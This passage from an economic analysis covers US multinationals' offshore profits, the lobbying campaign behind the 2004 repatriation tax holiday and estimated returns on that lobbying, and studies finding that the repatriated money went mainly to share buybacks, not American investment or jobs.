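Apple's position had been very different in 1996. It was short of money for restructuring costs and a debt payment, and it was considering a merger with Sun Microsystems. It had $1.1 billion in cash, but most of it was in foreign subsidiaries, and Apple would have had to pay tax to bring it home. An analyst quoted by Graham and colleagues compared doing so to taking money out of a retirement account early.

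Graham and colleagues tried to find out how common such costs were. In 2007 they sent a survey to the senior tax executives of 2,806 companies and received 744 usable replies. Their analysis covers 411 American companies with foreign earnings. They asked how the companies had financed their American operations without repatriating profits, apart from using the 2004 holiday.

| Action taken to avoid the repatriation tax | All companies with foreign earnings | Companies that used the 2004 holiday |
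|---|---|---|
| Borrowed in the United States | 43.6% | 56% |
| Held financial assets abroad that earned less than US ones | nearly 20% | 30% |
| Gave up a profitable US project | 3% | about 6% |

Nine percent of all the companies had considered selling assets, a division or the entire business. Nearly 5 percent had cut their dividend or decided against raising it.

Borrowing was by far the most common response. Consistent with this, 47 percent of the companies that used the tax holiday said the repatriated money had freed other cash to pay down domestic debt. On average, nearly three quarters of the repatriated money came from cash or the sale of financial assets, which suggests that most of it had not been invested in foreign operations. Companies borrowed most of the rest, so some of the profits they technically brought home were still invested abroad.

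The 6 percent that gave up a profitable project comes to only about seven of the 114 surveyed companies that used the holiday. But the companies that reported how much they repatriated accounted for 46 percent of all the money that qualified for it. The survey does not show how large the abandoned projects were, and tax executives may not know about every project their company rejected. Still, many of them disliked the tax and had little reason to play down its harm, and few reported lost American investment. Graham and colleagues conclude that the lockout was substantial. Their evidence is strong on borrowing and low-return assets, but much weaker on investment in the United States.

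### Foreign acquisitions

A company could spend its foreign profits freely on foreign businesses, and might overpay for them. In 2011 John Chambers, chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, said the company used its overseas cash to create jobs, buy companies and build plants abroad, though he badly wanted to bring the money back.

Hanlon, Lester and Verdi (2014), in *The Effect of Repatriation Tax Costs on U.S. Multinational Investment*, tested whether this was a general pattern, using acquisitions by American multinationals from 1988 to 2004. Few companies published how much cash they held abroad, so the study used two substitutes. One is the repatriation tax a company would owe on a year's foreign profits, as a share of its total assets. The other is an estimate, based partly on confidential government data, of how much foreign cash the company held because of that tax.

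On either measure, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a roughly 5 percent higher likelihood of a foreign acquisition. This increase is relative, so a company with a 20 percent chance of making a foreign acquisition in a given year would instead have a chance of about 21 percent. Hanlon and colleagues found no such relationship for acquisitions in the United States, which makes it less likely that these companies were buying more businesses everywhere.

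The same increase in tax-induced cash was associated with a return on the buyer's shares that was 0.32 to 0.38 percentage points lower from two days before each announcement to two days after. That difference equaled about 5 to 6 percent of the acquisition price, or $5 million to $6 million per deal. Domestic acquisitions showed no similar effect.

The fall in share prices suggests that some managers with a lot of foreign cash overpaid or bought businesses they should not have bought. If the acquisitions had been better for shareholders than paying the repatriation tax, share prices should have risen. Hanlon and colleagues acknowledge that investors may instead have expected even better deals. They also found that foreign acquisitions fell relative to domestic ones in the year after the 2004 Act, when many companies had just brought cash home. This supports a causal link, although companies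 facing a high repatriation tax may have differed from others in ways the study could not measure.

### What the parent could not pay for

Ezrati told the subcommittee that Hewlett-Packard could use only American funds to pay dividends to US shareholders, contribute to the US pension plan, repay US debt and buy US companies. But the parent could borrow money from its subsidiaries and spend it in the United States, and one Hewlett-Packard presentation described these loans as the main source of money for buybacks and acquisitions. The parent could not keep the subsidiaries' money permanently without paying the tax.

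For a company that could borrow as cheaply as Apple, borrowing $100 to spend in the United States cost about $1.20 a year in after-tax interest, less whatever its foreign cash earned. Raising the same $100 by repatriating profits would have cost about $54 in tax immediately. A company with poor credit, like Apple in 1996, had to pay that tax or give up the spending, so its offshore profits were trapped in a meaningful sense. But by the 2010s such companies held little of the offshore cash. Most of it belonged to a few very large companies, many of which could borrow easily.

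## How companies won the 2004 tax holiday and what their lobbying returned

Drug and technology companies began lobbying Congress for a lower tax on repatriated profits as early as 2002, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Homeland Investment Act* (Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, 2008). A holiday would permanently remove most of the tax, while borrowing at home instead of repatriating profits only postponed it.

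### From a separate bill to part of a larger one

In February 2003 Representative Phil English, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill to let companies bring foreign profits home at a 5.25 percent tax rate for a limited time. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Homeland Investment Act of 2003* (2003), lists three cosponsors, including Kevin Brady, who later asked Barthold for the 2016 estimate of offshore earnings.

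*Tax Exemption for Repatriated Foreign Earnings* (Brumbaugh 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, lists two similar bills from early 2003. That May, the Senate included a tax holiday in its version of a large tax cut, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the holiday from the final law.

A trade dispute gave the lobbyists another chance. The United States gave exporters a tax break that the World Trade Organization had ruled an illegal subsidy. In March 2004 the European Union began charging a 5 percent tariff on certain American goods and planned to add a percentage point every month until Congress repealed the tax break. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014, *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*). Companies competed over how Congress should hand that money back. Exporters with little business abroad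 wanted a lower tax on manufacturing in the United States, while multinationals wanted the tax holiday.

Many multinationals also pressed for the repeal itself. Tax Notes (2003) published a letter that a group of companies sent that year to Tom DeLay of Texas, the House majority leader. A nearly identical letter to the Speaker, Dennis Hastert of Illinois, appears in Tax Notes' *Illinois Businesses' Letter to Hastert Urging Repeal of FSC/ETI* (2003). The first letter described how the existing rules harmed Texas companies and the second how they harmed Illinois companies, but ten companies signed both, including Hewlett-Packard, Citigroup and Wal-Mart.

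The House Ways and Means Committee first approved a version of the export bill without a holiday, as the Manzella Report, a trade publication, noted at the time. By the following spring both chambers had added one. The Senate passed its bill on May 11, 2004, by 92 votes to 5, and the House passed a different version on June 17, by 251 to 178. The Senate bill replaced the ordinary tax on extra dividends with a 5.25 percent charge. The House bill let companies deduct 85 percent of those dividends from their taxable income, which gives the same rate for a company taxed at 35 percent. The final law used the House method and took effect on October 22.

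These votes don't show how many members supported the holiday itself. The bill also contained tax breaks for tobacco farmers, cruise-ship owners and makers of bows and arrows, among others, and Congress had to pass legislation to end the European tariffs. The Senate rejected a second holiday in 2009, when it was considered as a separate proposal.

### The coalition

The main lobbying group, the Homeland Investment Coalition, existed only to win a lower tax on repatriation. Its 63 member companies and organisations included Apple, Altria, Eli Lilly, Hewlett-Packard and Intel. A second group, the Coalition for Fair International Taxation, supported it on behalf of more than thirty multinationals, including Bank of America, General Electric and Wal-Mart. According to the journalist Jonathan Weisman, drug and technology companies led the campaign.

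Hewlett-Packard was particularly active. Besides joining the coalition and signing the letters, it sent a tax executive to a Senate Finance Committee hearing on international taxation in July 2003, where he gave the *Statement of Daniel Kostenbauder* (2003). Outside groups helped too, including the 60 Plus Association, which campaigns for older Americans. It endorsed English's bill and cited official estimates that the bill could bring home $135 billion and raise $4 billion in tax.

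Companies also gave more money to the politicians who would write the law. Corporate political action committees, the funds through which companies support candidates, gave members of the two tax-writing committees $16.6 million in 2000–2001 and $20.7 million in 2003–2004, according to Dharmapala and colleagues. Nobody can tell how much of the increase was related to the holiday, because the tax-writing committees also handle all other tax questions.

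### The promise of jobs and the objections

Supporters in Congress said the holiday would create more than 500,000 jobs in two years, a number from a 2003 study by Allen Sinai of the consulting firm Decision Economics. J.P. Morgan analysts predicted about 600,000 jobs and a 2 to 3 percent increase in business investment over two years.

J.P. Morgan also surveyed companies confidentially about what they would do with the money, and published the results in September 2003. The companies said they would mainly pay down debt, finance capital spending, and fund research, venture capital and acquisitions. The survey was weak evidence for the jobs forecast, because paying down debt does not directly create jobs and companies that wanted the holiday had an incentive to name uses that Congress would like. J.P. Morgan itself later brought money home under the holiday. Dharmapala and colleagues later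 found that even the companies that had lobbied for the law did not invest more in the United States because of it.

The promise still appealed to both parties. English told the House that the holiday was "one of the strongest stimulus proposals brought before Congress in recent years", according to floor speeches collected by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, also argued that it would bring investment to the American economy.

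President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers said the holiday "would not produce any substantial economic benefits", and the Treasury Department opposed it. Phillip Swagel, a former chief of staff of the council, later told Weisman that pushing the money out of a helicopter over Beverly Hills would have stimulated the economy just as well.

In the economists' main argument, as Brumbaugh explains it, a company builds a factory if it expects the factory to earn more than its investors require. Bringing cash home doesn't change what the factory would earn or what investors require, so the company would probably pay the cash to shareholders or reduce its debt. This argument assumes that the company could already raise money for its good projects. Supporters of the holiday assumed instead that American multinationals were short of cash at home.

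The bill required each company to adopt a plan for investing the repatriated money in the United States. The economist Kimberly Clausing objected that money is fungible, meaning that one dollar can replace another. A company that already planned to spend $100 million of domestic profit on a factory could use $100 million of repatriated profit instead, then spend the domestic profit on buying back its shares. It would have followed its plan without building anything extra.

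Brumbaugh also objects that companies converting foreign currency into dollars would push up the dollar's value and hurt American exports. This effect may have been small, because foreign subsidiaries could already hold much of their cash in dollars. Brumbaugh's other objection is that the holiday rewarded past decisions. Companies had invested abroad expecting to pay the full repatriation tax one day, so a lower rate on the resulting profits was a windfall for their shareholders.

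The official revenue estimate made the holiday easier to pass. The Joint Committee on Taxation predicted that the holiday would raise $2.8 billion in 2005 but lose $3.3 billion over ten years. Companies would immediately pay some tax on dividends they would otherwise have paid later, and the Treasury would lose about $6.1 billion over the nine years after 2005. Several members of Congress had taken up the idea in spring 2003, especially after they learned of the early gain.

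### Why a larger stock creates more pressure

A company's stake in a holiday is the cut in its tax rate multiplied by the amount it would bring home:

stake = (t₀ − t₁) × D

A company's stake in the holiday was the tax it would save, (t₀ − t₁) × D, where t₀ is its ordinary repatriation tax rate, t₁ is its rate during the holiday, and D is the profit it would repatriate. The 2004 Act exempted 85 percent of qualifying dividends, so t₁ was roughly 15 percent of t₀ and the stake was about 0.85 × t₀ × D.

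For a company that had paid no foreign tax, the US tax rate fell from 35 to 5.25 percent, a cut of 29.75 percentage points. In the earlier example of $100 of profit and $20 of foreign tax, the US tax fell from $15 to $2.25, a cut of $12.75. A company whose foreign tax rate exceeded 35 percent gained nothing.

The cost of a lobbying campaign hardly depends on D. A company needs much the same lobbyists, studies and meetings whether it has $100 million abroad or $10 billion. If a campaign costs C and raises the probability that Congress will pass the holiday by p, it is worthwhile when

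p × stake > C

Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and the company has paid no foreign tax on its offshore profits. If it has $100 million abroad, the tax holiday would save it $29.75 million, so the campaign must raise the odds of passage by about 34 percentage points to pay for itself. If it has $10 billion abroad, the holiday would save it nearly $3 billion, and an increase of about a third of a percentage point is enough.

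Companies also have more reason to lobby as their total foreign earnings grow. Brumbaugh reports that American companies had $403 billion of undistributed foreign earnings at the end of 1999 and about $639 billion three years later. At unchanged tax rates, the amount they stood to gain from a holiday would have grown by 59 percent, with no matching rise in the cost of lobbying. He estimates that about $479 billion of the later total belonged to companies without enough foreign tax credits to cover the US tax. A holiday with the maximum tax cut on all of that money would have saved them $142 billion.

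Each year, deferral therefore strengthened the lobby for a lower repatriation tax, and companies that left profits abroad in the hope of a lower rate had even more to gain from one.

The 2004 campaign fits this account but is a weak test of it. Lobbying grew along with offshore profits, but the trade dispute opened the way for a corporate tax bill at about the same time. Companies with more money abroad were also more likely to lobby. In the best-known study of the campaign's returns, by Alexander and colleagues, the 93 companies that lobbied brought home an average of about $2.2 billion each, while the other 383 averaged about $235 million. But large companies lobby more on almost everything, so the difference may partly reflect their size.

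### Concentrated gains and free riders

The 2004 holiday helped very few companies. Tax Notes' *Advocacy Groups Criticize Lobbying for Repatriation Tax Holiday* (2011) reproduces a report in which opponents of a second holiday count 843 companies that used the first. They made up about 9 percent of American multinationals with foreign subsidiaries and 0.015 percent of all businesses that filed tax returns. Pfizer brought home $35.5 billion, Merck $15.9 billion and Hewlett-Packard $14.5 billion.

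The tax holiday's official ten-year loss of $3.3 billion comes to about $11 for each of the 293 million people then living in the United States. Few people would find it worthwhile to study a corporate tax bill, let alone campaign against it, to save $11. This imbalance between concentrated benefits and scattered costs, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous, helps explain how a small group can win a law that most economists consider poor policy.

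Domestic companies had more reason than most to object to the holiday, because they could not use the tax break it gave their multinational competitors. But the same bill gave manufacturers a new deduction for US production, which cost the Treasury more than the holiday did. Combining the two measures probably weakened opposition from the companies best able to organise it.

Congress offered the holiday to every company with qualifying dividends, whether or not it had helped to pay for the campaign. A company could leave the lobbying to companies such as Apple and Eli Lilly and still get the same low rate, though if every company had done so, there would have been no campaign. The 383 companies in Alexander and colleagues' sample that did not lobby brought home about $90 billion, which saved them up to $27 billion in tax at the maximum cut.

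A few companies with very large stakes can overcome this problem. Pfizer's stake was worth up to $10.6 billion, so it could have paid for all $282.7 million of the lobbying that Alexander and colleagues counted and still expected to profit if that spending raised the odds of passage by 2.7 percentage points. Sharing the cost through a coalition made the decision to lobby even easier.

Lobbying can also influence the details of a law. The final law let a company bring home up to $500 million or the amount its accounts showed as permanently reinvested abroad, whichever was larger. The $500 million figure therefore did not restrict the companies with the most reinvested profits. Dharmapala and colleagues acknowledge that companies with low foreign taxes may have shaped particular provisions but do not identify any.

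### The estimate of $220 for every dollar

Researchers can rarely calculate what a company gains from lobbying, because most laws have indirect effects over many years and tax returns are confidential. The 2004 holiday was an exception because it applied for only one tax year and companies generally disclosed in their audited accounts how much they had brought home.

Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, used these disclosures to compare the tax that lobbying companies saved with what they spent. They found 476 companies that reported enough detail, with $298 billion of repatriated profits between them. They collected lobbying expenditures from official databases and annual reports. The 93 companies that had lobbied for the lower rate accounted for $208 billion, or 70 percent of the money. These companies had spent $282.7 million on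 lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax:

$62.5 billion ÷ $282.7 million ≈ 221

Alexander and colleagues put the return at more than $220 for each dollar spent on lobbying, or 22,000 percent. Companies that spent more than $1 million did slightly better, according to the University of Kansas's announcement, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009). Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million on lobbying in 2003 and 2004 and saved more than $2 billion, at least $235 per dollar.

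The saving of $62.5 billion is 30 percent of $208 billion, about the largest tax cut the law allowed. The maximum cut, 29.75 percentage points, would have saved $61.9 billion. The estimate is therefore right only if these companies had paid almost no foreign tax on the money. That may be nearly true for profits from tax havens, but the estimate overstates the saving on profits that foreign governments had taxed.

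It also assumes that without a holiday the companies would have brought home the same $208 billion and paid the full tax, which most of them would not have done. The Joint Committee expected companies to repatriate about $100 billion even under the ordinary rules, according to the Senate subcommittee. That is 32 percent of the $312 billion that all companies repatriated. If the same proportion held for the lobbying companies, they would have repatriated about $67 billion anyway, and the holiday would have saved them about $20 billion on that money, or $70 per dollar of lobbying.

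The companies also gained from the holiday on the remaining $141 billion, but less than the estimate implies. They would have left this money abroad at a 35 percent tax but brought it home at 5.25 percent, so having it in the United States was worth at least 5.25 cents on the dollar to them, but less than 35 cents. Their gain was therefore between nothing and 29.75 cents on each dollar, or up to $42 billion in total. On these assumptions, each dollar spent on lobbying returned between $70 and about $220.

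The amount spent on lobbying is also uncertain. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do firms lobby?*) that the study counted all the companies' tax lobbying during the period, including lobbying on other tax issues. If only half of the $282.7 million concerned the holiday, the return would be twice as high. On the other hand, some companies had started lobbying in 2002, and the figures for Eli Lilly cover only 2003 and 2004.

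### The return on an extra dollar

The $220 figure is an average, the total saving divided by the total spending. A company deciding how much to spend needs to know the marginal return, the additional benefit from one more dollar, which can differ greatly from the average. If Congress was already likely to pass the holiday because of the trade dispute, an extra dollar of lobbying might have achieved almost nothing, despite the high average.

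Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the marginal return on lobbying. They studied 511 American companies with foreign operations and a long record of political donations, comparing the amount each brought home with the increase in its lobbying from the 2001–2002 Congress to the 2003–2004 Congress.

A simple comparison could mislead, because a company might lobby more for reasons unrelated to the holiday. Companies with plenty of money abroad might also lobby and repatriate more. Chen and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that should affect lobbying but have no other connection with the amount repatriated. They chose the political views of the member of Congress who had received the most money from the company in 2001–2002. If that member was conservative, the company should have needed less lobbying for a tax cut, since conservatives already favour lower taxes.

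In their results, a $1 million increase in lobbying went with extra repatriations worth 7.94 percent of a company's assets. For a company of median size, with $5.09 billion in assets, that is about $404 million. They assumed that the company had paid foreign tax at 25.59 percent, the median in their sample, which left 9.41 points of US tax. The holiday removed 85 percent of this, or about 8 points:

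$404 million × 8 percent ≈ $32 million

An extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million of tax savings, or $32 per dollar. Chen and colleagues present this estimate as much lower and more reliable than the earlier one. But much of the gap comes from the foreign tax they subtract, not from the instrument. If the company had paid no foreign tax, the same $404 million would have saved it about $120 million.

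| Estimate | Cut in tax rate | Tax saved per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | about 30 points | $221 |
| The same, counting only money likely to come home anyway | 29.75 points | $70 |
| Chen and colleagues, increase in lobbying | 8 points | $32 |
| The same, with no foreign tax | 29.75 points | $120 |
| Chen and colleagues, total lobbying | 8 points | $7 |

The 25.59 percent rate is probably too high for the money companies repatriated, because at least half of the companies in the sample repatriated nothing under the holiday, and companies with low-taxed profits had the most reason to use it. But Chen and colleagues also assume that companies would otherwise have repatriated the same money and paid the ordinary tax, which makes their estimate too high.

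The instrument also predicts increases in lobbying poorly, scoring 2.79 on a standard statistical test for which Chen and colleagues cite a minimum of 8.94. It predicts total lobbying much better, but the estimated return based on totals is only $7 per dollar. Both estimates are of borderline statistical significance.

The instrument may also fail to separate lobbying from other influences. Technology and drug companies had unusually large foreign profits. If they also tended to support more liberal members of Congress, perhaps because many of the companies were in states such as California and New Jersey, their allies' views would be correlated with repatriation for reasons unrelated to lobbying. The analysis controls for foreign assets and changes in research spending, but not for industry. Chen and colleagues argue that the companies' political ties came before the campaign, which they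 date to 2004. But the lobbying had begun by 2002, and the Senate put a holiday into a bill in 2003.

Even a better instrument could not fully solve the problem, because all companies faced the same law. Eli Lilly's lobbying may have made the holiday more likely, but the company got the same rate as those that stayed out of the campaign. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, companies that lobbied more brought more money home, but this does not show what would have happened if one of them had spent less on lobbying.

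For a company deciding whether to lobby, the relevant return is the increase in the chance of a holiday multiplied by the tax it would save, divided by what it spends. By Alexander and colleagues' figures, the whole campaign paid for itself if it raised that chance by about half a percentage point. If the companies saved only $20 billion, it needed to raise the chance by about 1.4 points. Both thresholds are low, so the lobbying was probably a good investment even if it had little influence.

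Lobbying may have influenced the result without changing anyone's opinion about taxes. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies can use lobbying spending to show busy politicians which causes matter most to them. That would have been useful in 2004, when several groups wanted a share of the same $50 billion.

Political scientists have puzzled for decades over why companies do not spend far more on lobbying if it pays so well. One explanation is free riding, since a company pays for all its own lobbying but receives only part of the benefit. Another is that the published returns come from a successful campaign. Companies also pay for campaigns that fail and return nothing, such as the 2011 coalition's campaign for a second holiday.

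A study by Rode deals with this problem by estimating how much lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing. It uses a prediction market, where people bet on political outcomes, to estimate how the Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009–2010 would affect each company's value. The average return on lobbying was more than 400 percent, and lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. If the 2004 campaign had raised the chance of a holiday by 12 percentage points, its expected return would have been about $8 per dollar spent on lobbying, assuming the companies saved $20 billion, or about $27, assuming they saved $62.5 billion.

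## What came back under the 2004 holiday and where it went

Companies brought home $312 billion at the reduced rate under the 2004 Act. Most researchers who traced the money found no general rise in American investment or employment. They disagree much more about how much went to shareholders, with estimates ranging from about 10 to 92 cents of each dollar.

### What the law offered and required

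The holiday's 85 percent deduction cut the top tax rate on repatriated profits to 5.25 percent, but companies also lost 85 percent of the usual credit for foreign tax. For example, a company with $100 of profit and $20 of foreign tax counted $15 as taxable income, owed $5.25 on it, subtracted a $3 credit and paid $2.25, instead of the $15 it would have paid without the holiday.

The subsidiary had to pay the dividend in cash, and only dividends above the company's usual level qualified. To calculate that level, companies took their repatriations for the previous five years, dropped the highest and lowest, and averaged the other three (Blouin and Krull, 2009, *Bringing It Home*). A company that had brought home $10 million, $20 million, $20 million, $50 million and $200 million had an average of $30 million. If it then repatriated $400 million, $370 million could qualify.

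The cap was the larger of $500 million or the permanently reinvested earnings shown in a company's accounts filed by June 30, 2003. According to Faulkender and Petersen (2012), in *Investment and Capital Constraints*, Congress kept that date even though the law took longer to draft than planned, because a later date would have let companies raise their limit by relabelling more profits as permanently reinvested.

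Two further rules closed loopholes. The Statistics of Income Bulletin's *The One-Time Received Dividend Deduction* (2008) explains that a company had to subtract any increase in its subsidiaries' debts to related companies from the dividends that qualified. Otherwise a parent could have lent a subsidiary money and taken it back as a dividend. Companies also could not use tax losses to cancel the tax on the remaining 15 percent, which the truck maker Navistar gave as its reason for staying out. The oil company Unocal stayed out because it already paid more than 35 percent in tax abroad, so the holiday would have saved it nothing.

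A company's chief executive and board had to approve its plan for investing the money in the United States. The plan could include hiring and training, infrastructure, research, capital investment, and "financial stabilization" (including paying down debt) to keep or create jobs. Official guidance in 2005 added advertising and some acquisitions. The law ruled out only executive pay, but the guidance also excluded dividends, share buybacks, tax payments, and purchases of debt securities or small stakes in other businesses.

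The same guidance did not require companies to trace the money, saying that tracing would be too difficult to administer. It also did not require them to spend more on the permitted uses than they had in earlier years.

### How much came home, and to whom

The IRS counted about 840 companies that repatriated nearly $362 billion. Of that, $312 billion qualified for the 85 percent deduction, so the companies deducted about $265 billion. Dharmapala and colleagues cite government data showing that American multinationals repatriated an average of $62 billion a year from 2000 to 2004. Repatriations rose to $299 billion in 2005 and fell to $102 billion in 2006.

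A few large companies accounted for most of the money, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations:

| Group | Share of the 843 companies | Share of qualifying money |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 companies | 0.6% | 28% |
| Top 15 companies | 1.8% | 52% |
| Drug manufacturers | about 3% | nearly a third |
| Computer and electronics manufacturers | about 10% | 18% |

Much of the repatriated cash came from tax havens. Of 19 large companies in the subcommittee's survey, seven drew more than 90 percent of theirs from places such as Bermuda, Ireland, Singapore and Switzerland. The figure was 96 percent for Merck and 100 percent for Schering-Plough. When the staff asked several companies about the subsidiaries that had paid the dividends, most described them as holding companies, some with no office and few or no full-time employees.

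The tax bills also suggest that foreign governments had taxed these profits lightly. Faulkender and Petersen calculated the tax rate for the 69 percent of repatriating companies in their sample that disclosed both the amount they repatriated and a positive tax bill. The median was 5.2 percent, almost the holiday's full 5.25 percent rate. This is only a rough guide, because state taxes raised the figure and foreign tax credits lowered it. But it supports the assumption that the companies had paid very little foreign tax on the money, which underlies the estimate of $220 in tax savings per dollar of lobbying.

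Some companies did not have enough cash for the dividends they announced. Pfizer planned to repatriate $37 billion but held only about $20 billion in cash and short-term investments worldwide at the end of 2004. About a quarter of the repatriating companies in Faulkender and Petersen's sample brought home more than their total cash at the end of the year before or after. They could borrow abroad to make up the difference.

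### How a company could obey the spending rule and change nothing

To illustrate Clausing's objection about fungibility, suppose a company expects $1 billion in cash from its American business and plans to spend $600 million on factories and research and $400 million on share buybacks. It then repatriates $500 million under the holiday, paying $26 million in tax. In its reinvestment plan, it assigns all $500 million to the factories and research.

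| | Without the holiday | With the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the American business | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Repatriated cash | $0 | $500 million |
| Tax on the repatriated cash | $0 | $26 million |
| Factories and research | $600 million | $600 million |
| Share buybacks | $400 million | $874 million |

The company needs only $100 million of domestic cash to complete the $600 million programme. It uses the other $900 million to pay the tax and buy back shares. An auditor would find that every repatriated dollar went into a factory or a laboratory, as the law required. But the company has built nothing extra, and its buybacks have risen by 95 cents for each dollar repatriated.

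Starwood, the hotel group, announced a $550 million repatriation on the same day it approved a $1 billion buyback. A spokeswoman said the repatriated money would pay for the permitted uses and free up money that Starwood would otherwise have spent on hiring and training.

The subcommittee's staff called the lack of a tracking requirement a "major statutory failing", but tracking would not have stopped the company in the example. Congress would have needed to require each company to spend more than it would have anyway, and nobody outside a company can observe what it would have spent. Comparing spending with earlier years would have been a crude substitute because it would have rewarded companies that were already expanding.

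The rule could still restrict a company that repatriated more than it already planned to spend on permitted uses. If the company in the example had brought home $2 billion, its $600 million programme would have accounted for less than a third of the money. But it could have assigned the rest to debt repayment, advertising or acquisitions, and spread the spending over several years. The rule was therefore most likely to affect the few companies that repatriated very large amounts.

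Economists had some reason to hope the rule would work anyway. In studies of government grants, money given for a particular purpose often raises spending on that purpose more than simple theory predicts. This is called the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it lands. The holiday tested whether the effect also held for companies.

### The evidence from Commerce Department data

Dharmapala and colleagues used confidential surveys by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis from 1996 to 2005. Unlike most published accounts, these surveys separate a company's American activity from its foreign activity. The 2005 sample covers 924 multinationals, 261 of which repatriated profits.

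Researchers could not measure the holiday's effect simply by comparing companies that repatriated more with companies that repatriated less. A company with strong domestic profits might invest heavily and buy back shares while needing little cash from abroad. Another might repatriate money because it had already decided to build a factory. Either case could hide an effect of the holiday or make it appear to have one.

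They therefore used instrumental variables, the method Chen and colleagues later applied to lobbying. The first instrument was whether the company faced an above-median repatriation tax, relative to its size, in 2004. The second was whether it already had a tax-haven subsidiary or a foreign holding company that year. Average repatriations rose from $23.4 million in 2004 to $122.0 million in 2005 among companies with both characteristics, and from $17.2 million to $31.9 million among the others. The instruments scored 10.9 on a test of their strength, just above the usual minimum of 10.

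The table shows the estimated effect of repatriating one more dollar. The first set of estimates measures everything relative to the company's assets. The second uses plain dollar amounts, which gives large companies more influence on the results. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Effect of $1 more repatriated | Relative to assets | Range | In dollar amounts | Range |
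|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capital spending | $0.00 | −$0.25 to $0.25 | −$0.04 | −$0.20 to $0.11 |
| Pay and benefits of US employees | −$0.23 | −$1.27 to $0.80 | −$0.05 | −$0.39 to $0.29 |
| Research spending, worldwide | −$0.15 | −$0.39 to $0.10 | not given | not given |
| Dividends and share buybacks | $0.92 | $0.10 to $1.75 | $0.60 | $0.20 to $1.01 |

Only the increase in payments to shareholders is statistically significant. Most of the 92 cents went to buybacks, which suit a one-time inflow because shareholders expect dividends to continue but don't expect the same of buybacks. The estimated increase in buybacks was 79 cents, with a range from 6 cents to $1.51. As a rough check, Dharmapala and colleagues added up the figures for the companies that repatriated. From 2004 to 2005, these companies' repatriations rose by $207 billion and their payments to shareholders rose by $139 billion,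 or 67 cents per additional dollar repatriated.

The evidence against an increase is stronger for capital spending than for jobs. The dollar estimates make it unlikely that American capital spending rose by more than about 11 cents per repatriated dollar, but they do not rule out a much larger increase in pay. If the 500,000 jobs that supporters had promised each cost employers $60,000 a year, the total would be $30 billion, or about 10 cents per repatriated dollar, which is well within the margin of error. The study found no sign of these jobs but could not rule them out.

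Dharmapala and colleagues repeated the tests using average spending from 2005 to 2007, since companies might have needed more time to invest, and got very similar results. They also found no significant increase in investment at companies that seemed to have trouble raising money, using six measures of financial constraint.

They then tested the companies that had lobbied for the holiday, which might have been short of cash in ways their accounts did not show. Members of the Homeland Investment Coalition invested an estimated 20 cents more for each dollar repatriated, but the group was too small for a precise estimate, and the range ran from minus 48 cents to 89 cents. For companies that had given money to members of the tax-writing committees, the estimate was 6 cents, with a range from minus 16 to 28 cents. This narrower range is better evidence that the lobbying companies did not use most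 of the money for new American investment.

The increase in payments to shareholders came from companies with relatively strong shareholder rights. Companies whose managers had more protection against takeovers did not increase these payments. They also showed no significant rise in investment or in the chief executive's pay, so the study does not establish what they did with the money.

### Money that went out again

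The companies that repatriated $259 billion in 2005 also put $104 billion of new share capital into their foreign subsidiaries during 2004 and 2005. Dharmapala and colleagues call this round tripping, which means sending money abroad so that it can come back as a dividend taxed at the holiday rate.

A subsidiary might have spent $100 of untaxed profit on a factory, leaving it no cash for a dividend. Its parent could buy $100 of new shares in it, and the subsidiary could pay the $100 back as a dividend. No cash would have moved between them on balance, but the parent would have paid at most $5.25 in tax to replace $100 of untaxed profit with share capital, which it could generally take home later without US tax. The restriction on loans between related companies did not prevent this, because the parent was buying shares in the subsidiary rather than lending it money.

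Companies invest in their subsidiaries every year, so not all of the $104 billion was round tripping. But the timing is suspicious, because companies that put new capital into their subsidiaries repatriated more than others in 2005, while in other years they tended to repatriate slightly less. If the entire $104 billion was round tripping, the net flow to the United States was only $155 billion.

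The round tripping also suggests that these companies were not short of cash at home. A parent that could not pay for good American projects would have had little money to send abroad. And if 40 cents of each repatriated dollar went back out, companies would have needed money from other sources to increase payments to shareholders by 92 cents, so the 60-cent estimate fits better.

### What the Senate survey found

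In 2009 the Senate subcommittee sent questionnaires to 20 companies, including the 15 that had repatriated the most, and its staff used the answers in their October 2011 report. The top 15 had brought home more than $150 billion. Their US employment fell by 20,931, or about 3 percent, between 2004 and 2007. Across all 19 companies whose answers the staff used, the combined fall was 13,585.

Pfizer and IBM account for the whole decline in American jobs among the top 15 companies. Pfizer cut 11,748 jobs and IBM cut 12,830, while the other 13 companies together added about 3,600.

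The survey has no comparison group of similar companies that did not repatriate, so it cannot show what the 15 would have done without the holiday. Their American workforce fell by 3.3 percent from 2003 to 2004, before most of the money arrived, and by 1.5 percent the next year. These figures do not support the claim that the holiday created jobs or that it destroyed them.

Acquisitions further complicate the job count. Oracle reported the largest increase in jobs among the top 15 and partly credited the repatriated money, which had helped it buy two American companies. But its American workforce grew by 4,440 in 2005, less than half the number of jobs it acquired with those companies. Oracle had moved existing jobs onto its own payroll and eliminated many of them.

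None of the companies could say how many jobs the money had paid for. Johnson & Johnson wrote that it was "difficult to point to a direct connection" between repatriation and jobs or research. Only Oracle and Microsoft said the money had contributed to an increase in jobs.

At the top 15 companies, share buybacks rose by 16 percent in 2005 and 38 percent in 2006. Total pay for their five highest-paid executives rose by 27 percent and then 30 percent. Research spending kept growing at about the same rate as before. Like the job losses, the increases in buybacks and executive pay are hard to attribute to the holiday, because both had already begun to rise in 2004. In a larger sample, Dharmapala and colleagues found evidence of a link between repatriation and buybacks, but not between repatriation and chief executives' pay.

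### How much shareholders really received

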